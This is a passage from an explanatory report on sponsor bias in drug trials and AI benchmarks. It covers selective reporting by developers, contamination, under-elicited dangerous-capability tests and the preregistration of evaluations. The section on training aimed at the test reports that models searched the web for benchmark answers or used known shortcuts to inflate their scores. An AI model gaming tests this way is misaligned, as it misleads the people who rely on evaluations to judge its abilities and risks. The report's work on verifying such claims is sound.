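Authors can report every number accurately and still write a conclusion that favours the sponsor. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies were more likely than other studies to have favourable conclusions (risk ratio 1.34), and that their conclusions agreed with their results less often (risk ratio 0.83). They graded the evidence on conclusions as low quality, one step below the evidence on results.

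A second Cochrane review found that articles summarising many trials were about twice as likely to favour the treatment in their conclusions when their authors had financial conflicts of interest. Two studies that compared the articles' results found no difference. Two studies are too few to rule out a difference in results, but the pattern is consistent with bias in how the conclusions are worded. A competitor can easily guard against that bias by reading the results and ignoring the conclusion.

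*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 influential trials. Industry had helped to fund 409 of them, and 89% of those favoured the sponsor's treatment. Siena and colleagues caution that their results "do not necessarily prove industry bias". Companies usually drop weak drugs before paying for a large trial, and doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a treatment that works. Trials funded only by industry shared their full protocols more often than the rest (92% against 72%), but only one of 303 had already made its data available to others. Outsiders could usually check the plan of such a trial but could not rerun the analysis.

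### Studies that find little or no effect

The evidence for sponsor bias is weaker when researchers compare the measured size of a treatment's benefit across similar trials. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined studies covering 2,725 trials and compared them within 264 meta-analyses, each of which pooled trials of a similar question. It divided the odds ratio in commercially funded trials by the odds ratio in the others, so a figure below 1 means commercial trials exaggerated the benefit. The result was 0.95 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.06), which is compatible with no effect of funding or with a moderate exaggeration.

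The researchers had planned to compare two groups of studies within this average. Studies that considered only whether a company had paid for the trial gave a ratio of 1.06, with no sign of exaggeration, while those that considered whether the company could influence the trial gave 0.88, an exaggeration of 12%. If that difference is real, a company's control over the design, analysis and reporting matters more than its money. Readers often cannot tell how much control the company had. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, and only 20 of the 95 papers that declared industry funding described the sponsor's role.

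A larger project may settle the average difference in results between commercially funded trials and others. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues assembled data on 4,936 trials for *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. Their preliminary ratio, from about a fifth of the data, was 0.90, with an interval from 0.84 to 0.96. For now, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, firmly links industry funding to favourable conclusions but says only that industry trials "might" report more favourable results.

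These findings conflict with Oostrom's less than they first appear to. Oostrom recorded which drug each sponsor had an interest in, whereas a study that labels whole trials as commercial may mix companies with opposite interests, whose biases partly cancel. Psychiatric trials also rely on an observer's rating of the patient, which leaves more room for judgment than a laboratory test, so the effect may be larger in psychiatry than in the rest of medicine.

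None of these researchers could assign sponsors to trials at random. Even when trials compared the same two drugs, a company may have recruited patients who were more likely to respond, without any paper recording it. Independent trials can also mislead. The nine in Heres and colleagues' collection had between 9 and 113 patients per group, often too few to detect a real difference, and academics with no financial stake in a drug still have careers to advance. An average across hundreds of trials is also a poor guide to any one of them. Cutting the benefit in every Wyeth trial by a fixed share would have penalised Effexor even in the two trials where it did not come out ahead.

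## AI developers' own scores compared with independent tests

A score in an AI developer's release announcement can be accurate and still mislead if the developer left out worse results. Rerunning a published test can expose a false score, but it won't reveal that the developer ran ten tests and published only the best three. Drug companies likewise seldom needed to falsify a trial, because leaving out the disappointing ones achieved much of the same effect.

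### Rerunning the same test

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared its own test results with published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions from the GPQA science benchmark. It used the best model it had already tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
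| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. The last row uses a third party's figure that Mistral endorsed, because Mistral had not published its own. Among the other seven, the developers' scores are 1.1 points higher on average, which could easily be chance. The close agreement counts in the developers' favour because testers run this benchmark in different ways. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists testing libraries that put the same questions to a model with different prompts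 and settings.

However, with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, the check would miss a published score that was exaggerated by less than roughly 4 to 6 points. The comparison also covers only one model per developer and uses a multiple-choice benchmark, which leaves little to dispute about harnesses.

Donahue (2026), a fellow in the AI safety research programme SPAR, found a larger gap across many more scores. *Close, But How Close?* compared 194 pairs of results in which a developer and an independent tester had measured the same model on the same benchmark. The developer's figure was on average 5.0 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 6.6, according to SPAR. American and Chinese developers did not differ significantly. This gives a government no grounds to discount only the other country's scores, though it doesn't prove that developers in both countries exaggerate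 equally.

The comparison's weak point is coverage, since Donahue tracked 447 models and 291 benchmarks but only 15 of those benchmarks had enough results from both developers and independent testers. SPAR's *How We Built This* reports an audit that found 27 faults in the project, including a bias towards reasoning models in the choice of variants, rough rules for putting scores on a common scale and arbitrary cut-offs for outliers. A single language model checked the doubtful matches. The same page describes a pair with a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the overall average, which makes no sense if the average is 5.0.

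Even if the five-point estimate is about right, developers may not have invented any results. An independent tester with hundreds of models to evaluate uses a standard setup, while a developer can choose the harness and budget that suit its own model. The Decoder mentions an independent study in which the programming scores of OpenAI's o1 varied widely depending on the framework used to run it. Some of the gap may exist because developers measure a system at its best, while independent testers compare systems on equal terms.

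Readers usually can't find out which explanation is right. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Where several parties had reported, the rate of disagreement depends on what is counted. Scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of such combinations, but in 94 of the 181 groups of results that came from more than one organisation. The 5% threshold does not account for chance variation. For 180 combinations, Reuel and colleagues had reports from both the developer and an outsider. The developers' reports included none of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on answer length, and the outsiders' reports included only 17% of them.

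### Choosing what to report

The evaluation researcher Lawrence Chan thinks that outright fraud is rare in AI announcements and that specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct. His July 2024 essay, *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, shows how correct scores can still make a misleading comparison. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, when the model reasoned step by step before answering. The scores it gave for competing models came from tests without step-by-step reasoning. Under the same conditions as those models, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI's caption disclosed the method used for GPT-4o but didn't make clear that the other models were tested differently.

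Anthropic had made a different choice a few months earlier, when its announcement of Claude 3 Opus used the scores OpenAI had published a year before for the original GPT-4, although OpenAI had since released better versions. Opus scored lower than the newer GPT-4 Turbo on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan had both scores. Chan still judged Opus the slightly better model, and he doesn't think the comparison was unreasonable of Anthropic, which included a footnote about higher GPT-4 results. Developers often update their models without publishing new scores, so even an honest competitor may have only old scores to cite.

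Developers also have latitude in choosing which benchmarks to report. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted in announcements of 139 model releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks it counted, 63.2% were each highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. The most frequently highlighted benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A competitor comparing two models from their announcements will often find few scores in common.

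Developers had also helped to create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. They also labelled the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others presented it as a test of reasoning or agentic work, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

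Baack and colleagues could see only what developers published, so they cannot say whether the missing scores were bad. A developer may build its own benchmark because no existing one covers a new ability. They also left out model cards, the longer technical documents that accompany many releases and often contain more results. Milgrom's argument about silence works only if everyone expects the score to be published, and with 231 benchmarks in circulation, hardly any missing score stands out.

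### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, let developers test unreleased models under false names.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected head-to-head comparisons from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. Developers could choose not to release a variant, and its score then stayed private. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, so the paper was in part a competitor's criticism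 of its rivals.

Singh and colleagues argue that this selection inflates the winner's rating, as the best-of-many calculation predicts. The dispute is over the size of the effect. Their paper reports simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's organisers object that such figures depend on how widely the researchers assumed the variants to differ, and are unrelated to real votes. The organisers estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

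In a real test, the researchers also entered the same Cohere model twice without telling LMArena. It received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, but a developer that publishes only the higher rating benefits from that error. The margins imply a standard error of about 11 points. If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good and had drawn similar numbers of votes, the highest-rated would have scored about 22 points too high. LMArena's estimate implies a smaller error per variant, as expected with more votes. Both figures are far below 100 points, although either could lift a model past several others.

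LMArena adds that some variants really are better and that it is good for the site to help developers find them. It promised that when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release. Fresh votes remove the selection error, but the scores of the other 26 variants stay hidden. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the organisers had not addressed this. He argues that the hidden scores would help the public judge how well a company is doing at building useful models.

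The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. LMArena points out that it published rules in March 2024 for testing unreleased models. But in the same reply, it promises that a future version of the rules will "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, so a small laboratory reading the old rules could easily have missed the opportunity.

Meta's use of the leaderboard caused a separate dispute. Its April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, credited a rating of 1,417 to "an experimental chat version". The version the public could download was different. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that LMArena then released more than 2,000 of the battles, in which the experimental model gave long, heavily formatted answers full of emoticons. When LMArena tested the downloadable version,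 it ranked 32nd.

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. Meta answered that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes that the rules did not forbid customised models and that Meta had correctly labelled the entry "Experimental". The rating was real, but it measured a model that almost nobody could use. The ordinary Maverick's GPQA Diamond score held up in Epoch AI's check, so a rival who relied on that check alone would have found nothing wrong.

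The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under the April 30, 2026 version, a developer must confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

The reliability of a held-out test depends on who has access to its problems and solutions. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of new, unpublished mathematics problems. The leading models could then solve fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved about 25%. Epoch AI disclosed on the same day that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and in January 2025 it confirmed that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not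 known this.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the organisation had made a mistake. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have pushed harder to be open with its contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the company had neither trained on FrontierMath nor used it to guide the development of o3, and had downloaded the problems only long after settling the training data. Epoch AI began withholding the solutions to about 50 problems to check OpenAI's results independently.

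When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported the previous December. Epoch AI offered several innocent explanations. OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing time, and it had run an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. OpenAI had also said in December that the 25% came from a setting with heavy computation, and in April that it had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. The drop is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers. Still, a competitor could not have ruled this out in December and would have found even an honest score hard to believe. OpenAI's promise was the only safeguard, and Epoch AI had kept quiet about OpenAI's role as sponsor.

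### K2-Think and its critics in Zurich

In September 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati technology company G42 released K2-Think. They said the small model could match much larger ones at mathematical reasoning, a claim that carried some national prestige. Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich who run the mathematics leaderboard MathArena published a rebuttal, *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*.

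The ETH researchers' most serious finding was contamination. About half of the 173 problems in one mathematics test also appeared in K2-Think's training data. They also objected to the comparison with other models, because another model drew up a plan for K2-Think and its score came from the best of three answers, while its competitors had a single attempt and no such help. Some competitors also ran at less than their full reasoning effort. In ETH's tests, K2-Think was competent for its size but fell short of the larger models it had supposedly matched, and even of OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS 20B.

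The developers' technical report provides a partial defence by describing K2-Think as a reasoning system and openly listing the planning step and best-of-three selection among its parts. A developer may report what its whole system can do, but it can't then claim to have beaten models it tested without the same aids. Describing K2-Think as a system also doesn't justify testing it on problems from its training data.

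The critics could make their case so quickly because K2-Think is an open-weight model and its developers had named their training data. Anyone could run the model and search the data for test problems. Critics can't do this when a company discloses neither its weights nor its training data, so the number of embarrassing findings about a developer is a bad measure of its honesty.

### Claims that a model is not dangerous

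Developers often benefit from low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They report these results in model cards and separate safety reports, but rarely in publicity. None of the 231 benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' collection dealt with safety.

In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reviews evaluation reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint is that the companies rarely explain how their results lead to their conclusions. OpenAI judged that o3 was close to its threshold for biological risk but had not crossed it. Yet o3 did well on all four biology tests in the report, matching or beating human experts on three, and OpenAI did not say what result would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests but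 gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant.

Stein-Perlman also argues that companies' own tests don't bring out everything their models can do. On some AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for an older version of Claude Sonnet, while METR got 0.51 from the same model. Google DeepMind raised its score on another research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by letting the model make several attempts. After Meta reported weak results on a set of cyber tests, other researchers improved the setup and raised the success rate from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked these examples because the public reports don't allow a systematic analysis. He does not think the Meta model was dangerous, but he thinks Meta had no good grounds for ruling that out.

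A statistical correction that stops a company from exaggerating a model's ability can also help it play down a danger, as a weak setup can. Chan describes an OpenAI experiment that tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack, with the work split into five stages. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate tests, so it used a stricter threshold for significance, and it reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the stages belong to a single task, and that adding them together produces a significant effect.

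The companies have answers to some of these criticisms. Anthropic had already warned in its report that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, though Stein-Perlman wanted to know why. One reader defended Anthropic's high thresholds by arguing that short tests make models look more useful than they are in real work, which requires long memory and continual learning. If so, a model might match experts on a biology quiz and still be little help in a laboratory. The argument may be right, but a company that relies on it should include it in its report.

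By August 2025, according to Stein-Perlman, companies had started to base their safety claims on safeguards, and not only on their models' lack of ability. This is more candid about what the models can do, but it means outsiders need to know how well the safeguards withstand attack. OpenAI's May 2026 guide for outside testers would address much of the complaint about elicitation if companies followed it in their own reports.

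In June 2026, published results still fell far short of that standard. No result from the tests of AI agents in Reuel and colleagues' collection came with both the evaluation plan and the limits set on the agent. Fuller reporting would help, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes how hard it is to prove that a system cannot do a dangerous task.

### Training aimed at the test

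Comparing a developer's benchmark score with an independent tester's does not reveal whether the model was trained on the benchmark's public questions, because both will measure the same high score when they run the same questions. Epoch AI's check and Donahue's both have this limitation, and SPAR lists it among the limitations of the study. A model that has memorised the answers may even give more consistent results than one that has to work them out.

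A developer can also practise for a test without having seen the questions. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 requests that imitates Chatbot Arena. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons with no Arena data in the mixture, and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of it. LMArena objects that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human voters. That is a fair objection to a claim about the leaderboard, but the experiment still shows that practice on similar material can double a benchmark score with little benefit on other kinds of task. An outsider who reran ArenaHard would have confirmed the higher score.

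Models that can search the web or inspect files may also find the answers during the test. NIST reports that the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and that their performance fell by about 15% once it blocked a site that hosted many of the answers. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined five cases in which a model could use a known shortcut, and found that the shortcut raised the score by 0.45 to 1.00 above what the model's intended ability would have earned. In the mildest case, a set of science problems, models had searched for the paper that contained the solution. The five cases are not a sample of all benchmarks, so they can't be used to estimate an average effect. But an independent tester who leaves the same shortcut open will reproduce the inflated score, and may in good faith confirm the developer's claim.

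Agreement between a developer's score and an outsider's is no more reassuring when the developer's score may be too low. If the outsider uses the developer's harness and budget, a poor setup will hold the model back in both tests. METR used its own setup to test the older Claude Sonnet and got a score more than twice Anthropic's.

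## Registering a test before it is run

Preregistration addresses the problem of unpublished results. Before running a test, the tester publicly records what they will measure and how. Anyone can later compare this record with the report and notice a missing result or a changed scoring rule. Leading medical journals have required such records since 2005, so there is evidence about what registration changes and where it fails.

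### Results before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 later trials (8%). None of the earlier trials was registered before publication, but all the later ones were, on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government registry that opened in 2000.

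Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the data, almost half of the later trials could have reported a success, which is not far below the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin could rule out tougher comparators as an explanation for the fall, because about 60% of the trials used a placebo in both periods. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving a new treatment less to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. They state that their design does not allow a causal conclusion. Another reason for caution is that 18 of the 25 later trials on their list had funding before the registry opened, so many of those probably registered when they were already under way.

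*Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) examined 10,120 results from 4,810 drug trials for signs of manipulation. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. With honest reporting, results just past this threshold should be about as common as results just short of it. Among trials that registered after they had started, results were 54% more common just past the threshold than just short of it. Trials that registered on time showed no significant jump. Neither group showed a significant jump for secondary outcomes, which researchers have less reason to adjust because they matter less to regulators.

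Researchers who register on time may be more careful or more honest, so Decker and Ottaviani also compared trials with the same sponsor. In a narrow band around the threshold, the share of significant results was 10 to 12 percentage points lower in the trials that registered on time. This comes closer to a causal estimate than Kaplan and Irvin's comparison, because a sponsor's general habits and finances cannot explain the gap. But the estimate is imprecise, and the gap almost disappears when the band is twice as wide. A sponsor may also be more likely to register its better-run trials on time.

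Some psychology journals go further and offer Registered Reports, in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides, before any results exist, whether to publish. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. Leaving out replications raised the rate for Registered Reports only to 50%, according to the paper's preprint. Researchers choose the format themselves, perhaps for their riskier ideas, so registration may not explain the whole gap.

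None of these studies assigned registration at random, but they mostly agree on the direction of its effect. Oostrom's finding that the sponsorship effect shrank after journals began to require registration is consistent with them. But Decker and Ottaviani cite a 2015 working paper by Fang, Gordon and Humphreys that found no sign that the journals' requirement had reduced publication bias.

### Plans that nobody enforced

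A registered plan is of little use unless someone compares it with the report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, and found undeclared discrepancies in 58. The reports correctly presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new. Researchers can have good reasons to change a plan, so the project counted any declared change as correct. It did not establish how many of the undeclared changes made a treatment look better.

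Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, although all five journals had endorsed the reporting standard that the trials had breached. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours, which is more than most readers will spend.

Many registered trials never report results to the registry. Decker and Ottaviani found roughly 50,000 finished drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, and only 43.5% had posted any results there. US law requires many of these trials, but not all, to post results within a year of collecting the last data on a main outcome. Fines for missing the deadline can exceed $10,000 a day, but by April 2023 the authorities had issued only four notices and collected no fines. Still, unlike the investors in Dye's model,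 a reader of ClinicalTrials.gov can see which trials took place and have results due.

The plan may also be too vague to constrain anyone. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) covers 15,992 results from 314 articles on randomised trials in leading economics journals. Of these articles, 83 came from preregistered trials, but only 44 of those had a detailed analysis plan. Registration alone made no visible difference to the surplus of results just past the significance threshold, but the surplus was smaller when there was a detailed plan. Brodeur and colleagues warn that this might not hold if journals made plans compulsory, since researchers who now write them voluntarily may be unusually careful.

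ClinicalTrials.gov does not require a full analysis plan either, yet Decker and Ottaviani found no jump among trials that registered on time. One possible reason is that they counted only trials that registered by their start date, while Brodeur and colleagues accepted any date before the end of the trial. Another is that drug researchers have less choice over what to report. The drug trials in Decker and Ottaviani's data report about two results each on their main outcomes, while the economics articles contain about 51 results each. AI developers are closer to the economists because they can choose from hundreds of benchmarks and many ways to run each one, so they would need the detailed plan.

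### A sample registration for an AI evaluation

Suppose a developer claims that its model repairs more than 60% of faulty programs of a certain kind, and a competitor doubts it. They agree on an outside tester, who writes 200 new programs and keeps them secret. Before the test, the tester files the following plan in a public registry that records the date.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model repairs more than 60% of programs of the kind described |
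| Model | One exact version; the run stops if the server reports a different one |
| Benchmark | 200 new programs, with a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret file |
| Harness | A named version of the tester's software, with every instruction to the model attached |
| Budget | 2 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and three hours per program |
| Attempts and variants | One attempt per program, one variant of the model |
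| Scoring | Automatic checks; reviewers read every success and count forbidden methods as failure |
| Exclusions | A program drops out only if the tester's own repair fails the checks, and the next one on a reserve list replaces it; one rerun after a server fault |
| Decision | 132 or more repairs support the claim; 108 or fewer count against it; anything between leaves it open |
| Earlier trials | 14 versions of the instructions, tried on 50 separate practice programs |
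| Publication | The tester publishes within 30 days whatever the result, and lists every departure from the plan |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if the file changes. It lets the tester prove later that the programs were chosen before the test, without showing them to anyone in advance.

The decision rule takes a little arithmetic. A model that truly repairs 60% of such programs would repair 120 on average. To keep the chance of wrongly supporting the claim below 5%, the pass mark has to exceed

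$$120 + 1.64 \times \sqrt{200 \times 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 131.4$$

so it is 132. A model that truly repairs 70% would pass about nine times out of ten. By the same reasoning, a score of 108 or lower would be surprising for a model at 60%. Without an agreed rule, a score of 125 would start an argument, because the developer could point out that it is above 60% and the competitor could put it down to luck.

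If the developer wants to enter 20 variants and be judged on the best, the pass mark rises to 140, assuming the variants' errors are independent. The tester then publishes all 20 scores. Extra attempts matter even more. A model with an independent 60% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in three attempts 94% of the time, so a report that left out the number of attempts could make a mediocre model look nearly perfect.

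If 60% were instead a danger threshold, the developer would want a low score. The tester should then accept the claim that the model is below the threshold only at 108 repairs or fewer, and treat a score in the undecided range as a reason for protective measures. The plan would also need to require a minimum amount of elicitation, or the developer could pass by insisting on a poor harness. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposed that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind an evaluation, including that testers have drawn out the model's full ability. Development would have to stop if the justification was inadequate or if a model crossed a threshold set in advance.

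### Proposals and early uses in AI

The 2023 paper *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* tested registration in machine learning by giving researchers a short template for a practice exercise. Without the template, several of them might have reported biased performance estimates.

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete recent proposal. It divides an evaluation into six phases and places registration after the third, when the evaluators have settled the goals, design and project plan but have not collected any data. They add the final report to the same record and explain in it each departure from the plan. Carro and colleagues note that UK AISI said in 2024 that it already used preregistration to speed up its work while maintaining quality. CAISI has chosen benchmarks in advance when testing a rival country's models.

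Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much freedom researchers can have when they don't register a plan. She ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the effect in which an irrelevant number pulls a model's estimates towards it. The versions differed in, for example, the model family, the instructions and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a check on one another. Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarks less exposed to this problem because their tasks and scoring are fixed. That is reasonable for a multiple-choice test, but in a test of AI agents the tester still chooses the harness and budget.

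Some researchers now register their AI tests in detail. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers wrote their predictions, pass criteria, exact prompts and scoring scripts into one file for each part of the study before they ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their software checked the model's identifier after every call and stopped if it was wrong. Because the provider supplies the identifier, this check is better at catching an accidental change of model than a deliberate one. The researchers' rules required them to leave the original file in place if they found a flaw in a plan after a test.

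*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) includes a table of its plans, with the date and outcome of each and a fingerprint for most. The table lists a null result, a hypothesis that the data did not support and a test that was never run, all of which an ordinary paper would probably leave out.

A date is convincing only if somebody other than the tester recorded it. Both projects describe files in their own records, and a sceptic would want a third party to have held a copy from the start. A reader also needs to know that the plan predates the data. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, has a time-stamped plan on a public registry, but its methods section describes the plan only as predating the preprint.

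Carro and colleagues allow evaluators to keep a registration private, which developers with trade secrets will want. But a developer can then hide a private plan along with a bad result. Publishing only the plan's fingerprint doesn't fully solve this, because a developer could deposit 20 different plans and later reveal only the one that matched its results. The registry should therefore number each developer's deposits and require the developer to reveal all of them by a fixed date, at least to a trusted reviewer.

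### New models, elicitation and private test runs

AI models change so quickly that a test plan may be useless within months. Vaccaro proposes registering rules for adapting the test. For example, the tester might commit to switching to an existing, harder set of tasks if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. Without such a rule, a developer could call a test outdated only when its model did badly. If a test needs replacing, running the old and new versions on the same model would show how much of any change in scores comes from the test.

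Elicitation is harder to plan because nobody knows in advance which instructions or tools will bring out a model's best performance. Testers can explore freely on practice tasks, as UK AISI does with its separate tuning set, and then freeze the setup before opening the secret tasks. The registration only needs to state how much effort will go into this exploration. If someone finds a better setup after the official run, the tester should publish the higher score and label it as unplanned. For a dangerous ability, that score should still count towards the safety decision.

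The most serious objection is that a developer can run the test privately and register it only after seeing a good result. Vaccaro quotes some economists who doubt that registration is worth the trouble, because AI tests take so little time and money to run. She replies that the ease of testing makes registration more necessary, since a researcher can try hundreds of versions unseen. Her template includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand. A dishonest developer can lie in response, though the lie would be on record if a former employee or a leaked log later exposed it.

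Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest ruling out private runs by registering a test now and running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. To see whether this works, they set up language models to give false answers on two tasks where the truth was known. In one, the models had to say which of a set of peer reviews were AI-generated, although all dated from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. In the other, the models compared food diaries from two consecutive days, and the second day was lower in calories only about half the time.

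A setup that produced a false finding on one model failed to produce it on the next in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues then registered their own experiment on March 25, 2026 and waited for the next eligible model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven setups that had produced a false finding on the previous model failed to do so on Grok 4.20.

Because Thomas and colleagues controlled the manipulation and knew the right answers, they could directly observe what their protocol blocked, which no study of medical trials could do. However, the 72.7% figure for the diaries should be given less weight, because chance alone could account for most of it. A setup counted as successful if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of only 100 pairs of days. A model guessing at random would reach that threshold nearly a third of the time, and would then fail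 to repeat it about 69% of the time. This is less of a problem for the reviews, because the correct number of AI-generated reviews was zero.

The protocol suits an outsider better than a developer. A competitor or a neutral tester could register a test today for a company's next flagship model but couldn't rehearse it, because they don't have the model yet. The company will have had the model for weeks or months before release, so it could rehearse. To make its own registered result believable, it would have to let someone else write the tasks and keep them secret until the run.

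## Experiments on who pays and appoints the auditor

A developer that lets an outsider write and run the test still has to persuade its rival that the outsider will report honestly. An outsider who depends on the developer for a fee or the next contract has a reason to be lenient. In Lizzeri's model of paid certifiers, buyers may learn little even when the certifier never lies. Experiments can test whether real auditors lie for their clients and whether better terms would stop them.

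### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat's plants with a high potential to pollute had been required to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator.

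The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. Auditors and people at the plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. The average price was about $480, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800. At those prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

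The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a reform with four parts:

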